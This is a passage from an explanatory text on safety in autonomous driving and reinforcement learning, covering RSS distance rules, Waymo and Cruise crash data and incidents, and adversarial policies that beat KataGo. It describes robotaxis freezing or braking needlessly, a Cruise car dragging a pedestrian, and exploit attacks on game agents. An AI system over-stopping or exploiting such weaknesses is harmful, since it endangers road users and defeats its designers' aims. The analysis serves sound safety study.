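They also compared the controllers with human drivers in dangerous moments. RSS made at least 80% of these moments less severe. In most of them, the less cautious version raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 with the other. A designer can therefore give up some of the original safety margin, and the controllers will still handle these situations considerably better than the human drivers did.

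Time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, is an imperfect measure of safety because it ignores what would happen if the front car braked. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car moving at 10 m/s just 3 cm behind one moving at 9.99 m/s. The time to collision is three seconds, so emergency braking systems that wait until only one or two seconds remain would do nothing.

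*Vision Zero* proposes a system for human drivers that starts to brake gently as soon as the RSS gap is too short. Gentle braking needs more room. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 50 m if it brakes at 4 m/s² immediately, but needs 69 m if it takes two seconds to build up to that rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that the system would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, whereas cars with existing warning and emergency braking systems have 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The 99% figure is a projection that assumes the system fails in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations.

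Under RSS, a driver who follows too closely is responsible for the danger this creates. Qi (2024), in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow*, shows that such a driver can leave a self-driving car with a choice between hitting the car in front and being hit from behind. Qi proposes that self-driving cars keep a larger gap than RSS requires, so that they can brake moderately and give the driver behind more time. Calculations based on recorded traffic suggest that if half of all cars did this, the risk from human error would fall by 80%. The road would carry fewer cars, and the size of the reduction would depend on the speed of traffic.

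RSS distances can also be longer than a particular situation requires. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes this to the allowance for response time and to cautious braking assumptions. For instance, a car 30 m behind another breaks the 43 m rule, but it will not hit the car in front if it actually brakes at 8 m/s². The proof also does not cover the effect on traffic, as *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) notes when it applies the same formula to aircraft following one another through urban air corridors.

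### Adding the rules to a learned policy

The rules don't cover where to go or when to overtake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use reinforcement learning for those decisions, with a reward for things like comfort, reaching the desired speed and staying on the route. RSS then limits the accelerations that the learned policy may command. It works like a shield, but it needs only the present positions and speeds and the agreed limits, while the Pac-Man shield had to calculate risks ten steps ahead.

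This separation also reduces the need for road tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to restart after every change to the planning software. The RSS proof does not depend on the policy, so a designer can retrain the policy without proving the rules again.

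*Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) combines a policy learned for highways with simple safety rules modelled on RSS. The rules are meant to ensure the car is never responsible for a crash. The experiments compare the policy with simulated manual driving, with and without measurement errors and imperfect drivers. The paper calls the policy "selfish", meaning it serves only the car it controls. Leaving more room than the rules require does little for that car, so the choice of limits probably matters more for this policy than for a courteous human driver.

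The limits on what other drivers may do can also be learned. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how nearby vehicles will move, estimates their maximum acceleration and braking from their past movements, treating highways and cities separately. This makes the predictions less cautious and closer to how people drive. A car that used such estimates to set its following distance could keep smaller gaps in calm traffic, but a driver who has braked gently all morning may still brake at 8 m/s² when a child runs into the road.

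## Robotaxis in traffic: crashes started by other road users

Even a car that follows every RSS rule can be hit while it waits at a junction. This happened in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 to a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reports that one person suffered life-threatening injuries and two others less serious ones. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, adds details from four local news outlets. An oncoming SUV hit one of two Waymo cars stopped at the junction, pushing it into the other Waymo and the vehicle behind. The SUV's driver was the person in critical condition, and police suspect that speed contributed to the crash.

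The Waymo had one car beside it, another behind it and the SUV coming from the front, so it probably had nowhere to go. In other crashes, one can at least imagine a way out. One example is a crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. According to Waymo's report to federal regulators, reproduced in The Machine Record, a Waymo was waiting at a red light when an SUV came up from behind at high speed, swerved across two lanes and hit the Waymo's rear corner.

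To get out of the way by moving forward, the Waymo would have had to run the red light before it was clear that the SUV's driver wasn't going to brake. From a standstill, accelerating at 3 m/s², it needs about 1.8 seconds to move 5 m. If the SUV was doing 30 m/s, the Waymo would have had to set off when the SUV was still 55 m away, and a driver braking at 8 m/s² can just about stop in that distance. A robotaxi that pulled forward every time someone approached fast would often enter a junction for no reason.

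In three crashes reported in The Machine Record, another driver hit a Waymo. In Los Angeles in September, an SUV crossed three lanes at high speed and hit a moving Waymo head-on. The Waymo had begun to slow down, which makes such a crash less violent but doesn't prevent it. In Las Vegas in July, an SUV hit a Waymo from behind as the Waymo slowed for a stop sign. In Atlanta in September, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo at a red light and injured a passenger in the Waymo.

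Waymo wrote the federal reports on these four crashes, and a company's account may favor its own car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to identify from such accounts which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact show that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them.

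### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with an injury over that distance. Waymo had about 183, or 82% fewer. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo, or 95% fewer. The counts include crashes that other people caused. The table shows the main types of injury crash.

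| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
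| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 | −59% |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. Assuming the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99% for serious crashes and from about 79% to 85% for all injury crashes. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

The benchmark is less certain than these intervals suggest. It starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%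 instead of 82%. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, including Kusano and Scanlon.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because there is nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. Among the more serious driverless crashes in the federal data, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When the automated car had a passenger, the share was 44%, which narrows the gap by about 42%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82% less frequent than the benchmark.

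### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It counted only crashes in the 2021 to 2024 federal reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Because there were only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be between 60% and 76%, even if the human rate is exactly right.

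IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city. Its figures sit oddly beside Waymo's.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher |

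The two columns cover different years and different kinds of crash. Austin had few miles in the earlier period, so its figure means little. San Francisco's figure is harder to dismiss. Waymo's adjusted benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the benchmark for Phoenix. Much of the 90% probably depends on Waymo's estimate of how dangerous the part of the city where it operates is for human drivers.

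Both comparisons still favour Waymo by a wide margin overall, but they apply only to Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS also warns that reading reports one by one will not work for much larger fleets, and that the federal data are not good enough to monitor those fleets continuously.

### Who hit whom

Waymo does not say who was at fault in its crashes, but rear-end crashes are some evidence. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often.

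Jang used the recorded points of contact to compare how often vehicles struck another from behind with how often they were struck. Across human drivers, this ratio is 1, because every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. For driverless cars in the more serious crashes, it was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times they were struck. The IIHS figures imply a similar ratio of 0.09/0.60 = 0.15, although both studies draw on the same federal reports. Jang's method needs no mileage data, so it also covers other operators. Without the largest operator, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

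A ratio like this can look good either because a car rarely hits others or because it is often hit. A robotaxi that braked abruptly for no reason would be rear-ended more often and so score better. Jang pointed out this weakness but found no sign of it in the data on how the cars were moving.

Waymo's table allows a rough estimate of how well its cars deal with other drivers' mistakes. The benchmark counts every vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice, once for the driver who started it and once for the other driver. Of the 404 intersection crashes expected of human drivers, about 202 would therefore have been started by someone else. Waymo's cars had 15 intersection crashes in total, so even if other drivers started all of them, the cars avoided about 93% of such crashes. Stopping at red lights and yielding properly could not achieve this alone, because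 a car that never made a mistake but reacted no better than a human would still have had about 202 crashes.

For rear-end crashes, by contrast, the same estimate shows almost no improvement. Human drivers would have been hit from behind in about 85 of their 169 injury crashes, and Waymo cars were hit from behind in about 79 of their 88, if Jang's ratio applies. The figures for airbag deployments also suggest little improvement. Teoh and colleagues found a larger reduction of 40%, but their figure covers fewer miles and includes many minor crashes. By either estimate, the robotaxi has the smallest advantage in crashes where it is hit from behind. It can hold back when it sees a driver about to run a red light, but it can do little about a driver behind it who fails to brake.

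A car that is struck by another vehicle can still be partly at fault. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, reviewed crashes for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In 94% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the other vehicle struck the automated one. But in two of the reports, the automated car had stopped at the kerb and a passenger opened a rear door into passing traffic. A company can reduce that risk by choosing where its cars stop and by warning passengers.

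### Replaying fatal crashes with the robotaxi in each role

Road data don't show what would have happened to a different driver in the same crash. To find out, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues rebuilt human drivers' fatal crashes in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software (*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, 2021). Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) reports 72 reconstructed crashes, all from the company's service area near Phoenix.

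The researchers simulated each two-vehicle crash twice. In one run, the software replaced the "initiator", whose unexpected manoeuvre led to the conflict, and in the other it replaced the "responder". Waymo (2021) reports 91 simulations, including 52 with the software as initiator, and the software avoided the crash in all 52.

That result was nearly certain in advance. If a drunk driver ran a red light at high speed, a car programmed to stop at red lights will not repeat the crash. The other 39 simulations are a better test of protection from other people's errors. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, the software avoided 82% of these crashes, made 10% less severe and made no difference in 8%, which corresponds to 32, 4 and 3 simulations. In all three crashes where it made no difference, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind. Road data showed the same weakness five years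 later.

Waymo ran the tests itself, using crashes from a single area with wide, sunny roads. All of the crashes involved human drivers, so the tests could not reveal new kinds of crash that a robotaxi might cause. Some of those drivers may have been drunk or distracted, which would make them easier to beat. Waymo (2022) describes a stricter comparison, with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict as it develops.

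Developers can also generate crashes that have not happened, but these are useful only if the other drivers behave realistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a crash generator. In real crashes, drivers tend to brake harder as the collision approaches, and CrashSim's drivers do the same. In two earlier generators, the other driver mostly kept accelerating towards the car under test.

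### A pedestrian thrown into a robotaxi's path

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that she was under the car.

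The first part of this crash resembles the cases used to train the rover, in which a learner could no longer avoid harm by the time it took control. But the car could have prevented the dragging by staying where it was. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. The rule failed here because the car had misidentified what had just happened. A designer who plans only for avoiding collisions can easily miss this kind of failure, because the decision that caused the further harm came after the collision.

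Cruise recalled its 950 driverless cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a crash. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators said the company had not been open with them about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, the car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 a.m. It turned onto 24th Street, where the girl was crossing in the middle of the block. The Washington Times (2026) reports that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, says she reported minor injuries and did not need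 an ambulance.

Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The car did well if judged from the moment she appeared.

The car's driving looks less good when judged from half a minute earlier. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. These all suggest that a child might run into the road. Under RSS, too, the car should allow for someone stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

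A slightly lower speed could have prevented the crash. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. If the girl had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked equally hard, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation uses Waymo's own figures and ignores that a slower car would have arrived a little later. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* points out that 15 mph is the limit in school zones and that the car was probably exceeding it moments before the crash.

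After the collision, a Waymo employee in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause. NHTSA opened a separate investigation five days after the crash.

### What caution costs on the road

A robotaxi that hesitates or brakes for harmless things can cause trouble that crash rates don't measure. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. If one of its cars stops suddenly and two drivers behind it collide with each other, the crash isn't counted. The human benchmark leaves out such crashes too, so the comparison is fair, but the harm still goes unmeasured. Blocked traffic isn't counted either, unless someone runs into the stopped car.

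There is little evidence on sudden braking. Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) reports that the other driver fled in 43 of 88 crashes over four years. Experts suggested confusion and sudden braking as possible reasons for the crashes, while Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to hit-and-runs. The figure is weak evidence about braking because drivers may flee simply in the hope that an empty car won't chase them.

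Jang's data on stationary cars are more informative. When another vehicle sideswiped a driverless car facing the same way, the driverless car was standing still 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles hit the same way. In crashes where one vehicle turned into the other's path, the driverless car was standing still 42% of the time, compared with 5% for human-driven vehicles. Some of these cars had probably stopped to avoid the crash, and others to pick up passengers. But stopping often where other drivers don't expect it also gives them more chances to hit the car.

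The clearest case of freezing came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many lights out, the requests piled up and the cars waited. Asking for help is a reasonable precaution at a single broken light, but it works badly when hundreds of cars need help at once, which is also when keeping traffic moving matters most. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

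Floods had a similar effect in Atlanta, where Waymo suspended its service because its cars could not cope with them, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Suspending the service keeps passengers out of floodwater but leaves them without a ride.

Waymo has also made its ordinary driving more assertive. Late in 2025, one of its product managers told the Wall Street Journal that this had been necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. The company has not published a before-and-after comparison, and its crash rates pool all versions of the software, but they allow a crude check. Over 71.1 million miles in an earlier release of the data, Waymo cars were in 34 crashes with an airbag deployment, or 0.48 per million miles. By June 2026, the total was about 80, so the rate over the roughly 200 million miles in between was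 about 0.23 per million. This drop makes it unlikely that the change caused a large increase in serious crashes. It doesn't show that assertive driving is safer, because the mix of cities also changed and the software improved in other ways.

Some of Waymo's failures come from too little caution. A stopped school bus is one of the clearest warnings that a child may run into the road, but School Transportation News reports that Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped buses in Austin, despite several attempts to correct the problem. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta. Nobody has shown that the more assertive driving is to blame.

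## Agents facing opponents that try to make them fail

No evidence suggests that the drivers who hit Waymo's cars did so on purpose. An opponent who wants an agent to fail is more dangerous, because it can make a rare situation common. If an agent mishandles a situation that comes up by chance in one game out of 100,000, it will rarely lose to ordinary opponents because of this weakness, but an opponent that can create the situation may win every time.

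The opponent has to find the weakness first, but it can learn to by trial and error, as the agent learned its task. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a 6-by-6 grid that an agent had to cross without a collision. Some opponents patrolled a few cells near the goal in a fixed order. Another learned from experience and earned 100 points for every collision. The learning opponent was the hardest to deal with, because it adapted as the agent's behaviour changed.

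### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group by occupying every free point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversary programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. The adversaries played against a copy of KataGo that never changed, so anything that worked once was likely to work again. They could also look up how KataGo's neural network would respond in any position.

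Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a second adversary.

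The second adversary exploits a different weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. It was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games when KataGo played at superhuman strength. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move.

The adversary loses at Go even to amateurs. But its attack on KataGo also works against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it. KataGo's strength against good players was therefore a poor guide to how it would do against a weak player that exploited its flaws.

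### Three defences and new attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, was to start a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions that the ring attack produces. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo.

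As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods and might therefore evaluate a large ring incorrectly.

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program, and the table shows how often these adversaries won. A "visit" is one step of the program's search before a move, and 64 visits are enough to make the December 2023 version of KataGo superhuman.

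| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
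| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the attack without a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Most of the other attacks differ from the original in ways a human player would hardly notice, such as the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. A beginner can learn to defend against all of them, but training KataGo against one version did not reliably protect it against the next.

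An agent loses to adversaries less often when it searches longer. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary that won 65% of games when the agent used 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. But the last adversary of the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so a designer cannot rely on search alone.

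Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. They suspect self-play is part of the problem, since an agent that only plays against copies of itself has little reason to explore strange positions.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games from the original ring attack, the combined network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement against a known attack, but no adversary had trained against the new network.

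In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed such attacks among the known flaws of superhuman game programs. KataGo's training page announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and transformer versions followed that summer. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports that the transformers make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Tseng and colleagues' smaller transformer was vulnerable to the ring attack, so switching to a transformer is not in itself a reason to expect immunity. A fair test would need an adversary trained against the new networks.

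### Training with an opponent

A designer can also use an adversary to train an agent before anyone else attacks it. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) did this with simulated robots. One learner controlled the robot and tried to maximise its reward. The other pushed the robot at chosen points, such as its feet, and tried to minimise the same reward. In symbols, the goal is

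$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\bar{\pi}} \; R(\pi, \bar{\pi})$$

where π is the agent's policy, π̄ is the adversary's and *R* is the agent's expected reward. A robust MDP has a similar formula, but there the minimum is over sets of probabilities instead of an opponent's policies.

Solving this exactly is impractical for a robot with many joints, so the two learners take turns:

1. The adversary's policy stays fixed while the agent learns to cope with it.
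2. The agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary learns to disrupt it.
3. The two steps repeat until neither policy changes much.

The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise learn to handle only one pattern of pushes. For example, a walking robot that always gets pushed from the left might learn to lean left, which makes it easier to knock over when the adversary switches to the right. Having the two take turns learning does not guarantee a stable result. They may cycle through the same strategies, as players do in rock-paper-scissors when each switches to whatever beats the other's last move.

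Pinto and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, using 50 policies for each task. On four simulated robots, including a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper, the agents trained with an adversary earned more reward on average, even in tests without pushes. They also coped better with changes in mass and friction. Pinto and colleagues had expected this, because extra friction acts on a robot much like a force pushing against its movement.

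Researchers still use the method. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternation to the control of small aircraft.

### Adding a safety requirement

An agent trained this way may still do dangerous things if they pay well enough. Ganguly and colleagues, whose merging car appeared in the first section, therefore add a limit on safety. The agent has a reward score *J*ᵣ and a safety score *J*ᵤ, and its task is

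$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\bar{\pi}} J_r(\pi, \bar{\pi}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\bar{\pi}} J_u(\pi, \bar{\pi}) \ge b$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those whose worst-case safety score is at least *b*. Here *b* is the lowest acceptable safety score, not the other party's action as in the first section.

The formula contains two minimums, and a different adversary may produce each one. Ganguly and colleagues make this point in general terms, but it also applies to their lane-merging example. A driver who closes the gap early stops the car from making progress but puts it in little danger, while one who leaves the gap open and speeds up once the car is halfway in hardly delays it but may hit it.

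Suppose the car has three options, with progress and safety each scored out of 10 and a safety limit of 6.

| Car's policy | Driver closes the gap early | Driver speeds up late |
|---|---|---|
| Push in | Progress 2, safety 9 | Progress 9, safety 2 |
| Merge gradually | Progress 1, safety 9 | Progress 5, safety 7 |
| Stay in lane | Progress 0, safety 10 | Progress 0, safety 10 |

Merging gradually is the right choice. Its worst safety score is 7, which is within the limit, and its worst progress score is 1, which is better than staying in lane. Pushing in is ruled out because its safety score can fall to 2.

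The usual weighting method, which the rover section described, would add the two scores together with a weight *w* on safety. A single adversary then tries to minimise progress + *w* × safety. In this example, no value of *w* leads the car to merge gradually:

- If *w* is 1 or less, the worst total for pushing in is 2 + 9*w*. Merging gradually can score no more than 1 + 9*w* in the worst case, so pushing in looks better. With *w* below 1, the adversary closes the gap early, and the car never learns how dangerous pushing in can be.
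- If *w* is more than 1, staying in lane scores 10*w*, which is more than 1 + 9*w*. The car would rather not merge at all.

Ganguly and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a penalty that applies only when the safety score falls below the limit:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\bar{\pi}} \big[\, J_r - \lambda \max\{0,\; b - J_u\} \,\big]$$

With a large penalty weight of λ = 10, pushing in scores 9 − 10 × 4 = −31 against the driver who speeds up late. Merging gradually never incurs a penalty, so its worst score equals its worst progress of 1. Staying in lane scores 0. The car therefore merges gradually.

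A single adversary is enough here because its best strategy depends on what the car does. It pushes the car below the safety limit if it can, since the penalty makes that the most damaging option, and otherwise it can only reduce progress. The car gains nothing from being safer than the limit requires, so it has no reason to stay in its lane forever.

### What the algorithm guarantees

In practice, the car has to learn how its own actions and the other driver's affect what happens next. Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns this with several neural networks. Where the networks' predictions differ, the algorithm treats the outcome as unknown and considers a range of plausible models.

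For each episode, the algorithm picks the agent's policy by assuming that the most favourable plausible model is true and the opponent is hostile. This encourages the agent to try actions whose results it doesn't yet know. The algorithm then picks the opponent's policy using the least favourable plausible model. The two play the episode, and the networks learn from the result.

The guarantees cover both reward and safety. The first limits regret, measured here as the worst-case reward lost over all episodes compared with the best safe policy. The second limits the total safety violation over *T* episodes:

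$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{0,\; b - J_u(\pi_t, \bar{\pi}_t)\}$$

A very safe episode cannot make up for a dangerous one. If the limit is 6 and the agent scores 4 and then 8, its average is 6, but the violation is still 2. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total regret and total violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so their averages per episode shrink towards zero. The agent may still break the limit while it learns.

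The proof holds only if the agent knows how reward and safety are scored and every episode has the same length and starting point. The true behaviour of the world must also lie within the plausible range given by the networks, and that range must shrink quickly enough as data accumulate. Ganguly and colleagues show that this shrinking is possible for some types of model. Small changes in the situation must cause only limited changes in what happens next, including in the adversary's reaction. A driver who suddenly decides to accelerate might not meet this last condition.

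The violation total also counts only violations under the adversary that the algorithm chose in each episode, whereas the original requirement covered every adversary. The total could therefore leave out a violation caused by a driver whose behaviour the algorithm never tried.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as episodes get longer, because the bound contains a factor raised to the power of the episode length. If that factor were only 1.1, a 500-step episode would multiply the bound by more than 10²⁰. The theorem shows that the agent eventually learns, but gives no useful estimate of how long that takes in a task of realistic length.

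Ganguly and colleagues tested the algorithm on two standard simulated tasks. In the first, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart while an adversary alters the speeds of both. The safety limit restricts how far the cart strays from the centre over an episode. In the second, the agent holds a pendulum upright while an adversary disturbs its angle and speed. The agent is penalised whenever the pendulum drops too low.

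With the cart, the new algorithm came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed within the safety limit. An earlier algorithm without a safety requirement earned slightly less and violated the limit from about episode 1,000 onward. With the pendulum, the new algorithm again stayed safe, but the earlier one earned more by remaining in the unsafe range.

Staying safe therefore reduced reward in one task but not in the other. The comparison shows that adding the limit works in these two tasks, but not that RHC-UCRL is better than other safe methods, because it was compared only with an algorithm that ignored the limit. Ganguly and colleagues have not tested RHC-UCRL on merging cars, and they leave real applications to future work.

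### The cost in ordinary conditions

Training for the worst case can make an agent much worse at its job when nobody is attacking it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured this on four simulated robots. The adversary slightly altered what each robot observed, such as its own joint angles, but did not push it. The table shows average rewards without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the share of runs that would have to be under that attack for worst-case training to earn more overall.

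| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack | Worst-case training: no attack | Ordinary training: worst attack | Worst-case training: worst attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 44% |

Without an attack, worst-case training reduced the robots' reward by between about a third and almost three quarters. Judged on average reward alone, it would be worthwhile only for a robot under attack about half the time or more. A designer might still choose it if a very low score meant a wrecked robot or an injured person, because the average can be high even when a few scores are very low.

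Li and colleagues argue that much of this loss in reward is avoidable. They consider only attacks too small to change which action is best, so the policy that is best without an attack is also best under one. Training misses this policy because learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps, and a very strong adversary creates many points where every small step makes things worse. The agent then gets stuck with a policy that is hard to disrupt but earns little. A version of training that adjusts the adversary's strength as the agent learns consistently did better than the standard version.

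Other results also suggest that robustness need not reduce reward. Pinto and colleagues' robots did better than the baseline even without pushes. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a method that beat its rivals both with and without attacks. Under the strongest attack, its two-legged walker scored 1,936, compared with 1,415 for the best rival. These studies used different attacks and baselines, so their scores cannot be compared with those in the table. Still, how much reward is lost clearly depends heavily on how the adversary is built.

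### How strong should the opponent be?

Worst-case planning suits Go better than driving because most drivers mean no harm. Experiments suggest that training against an adversary has the same limitation. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that a purely hostile adversary made a driving agent too conservative. Sometimes the agent failed so badly early in training that it never recovered. The adversary also learned to apply the largest possible disturbance all the time, so the agent got used to that pattern and handled others poorly.

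The usual reply is to limit the adversary. Pinto and colleagues did this from the start by capping the force it could apply. With a cap of zero, the method is just ordinary training, while an adversary with unlimited force can prevent the agent from ever succeeding. The designer has to choose something in between, and later researchers have looked for ways to make that choice less arbitrary:

- The 2019 driving study also gave the adversary a cooperative reward, which encouraged it to choose disturbances from which the agent could recover and learn.
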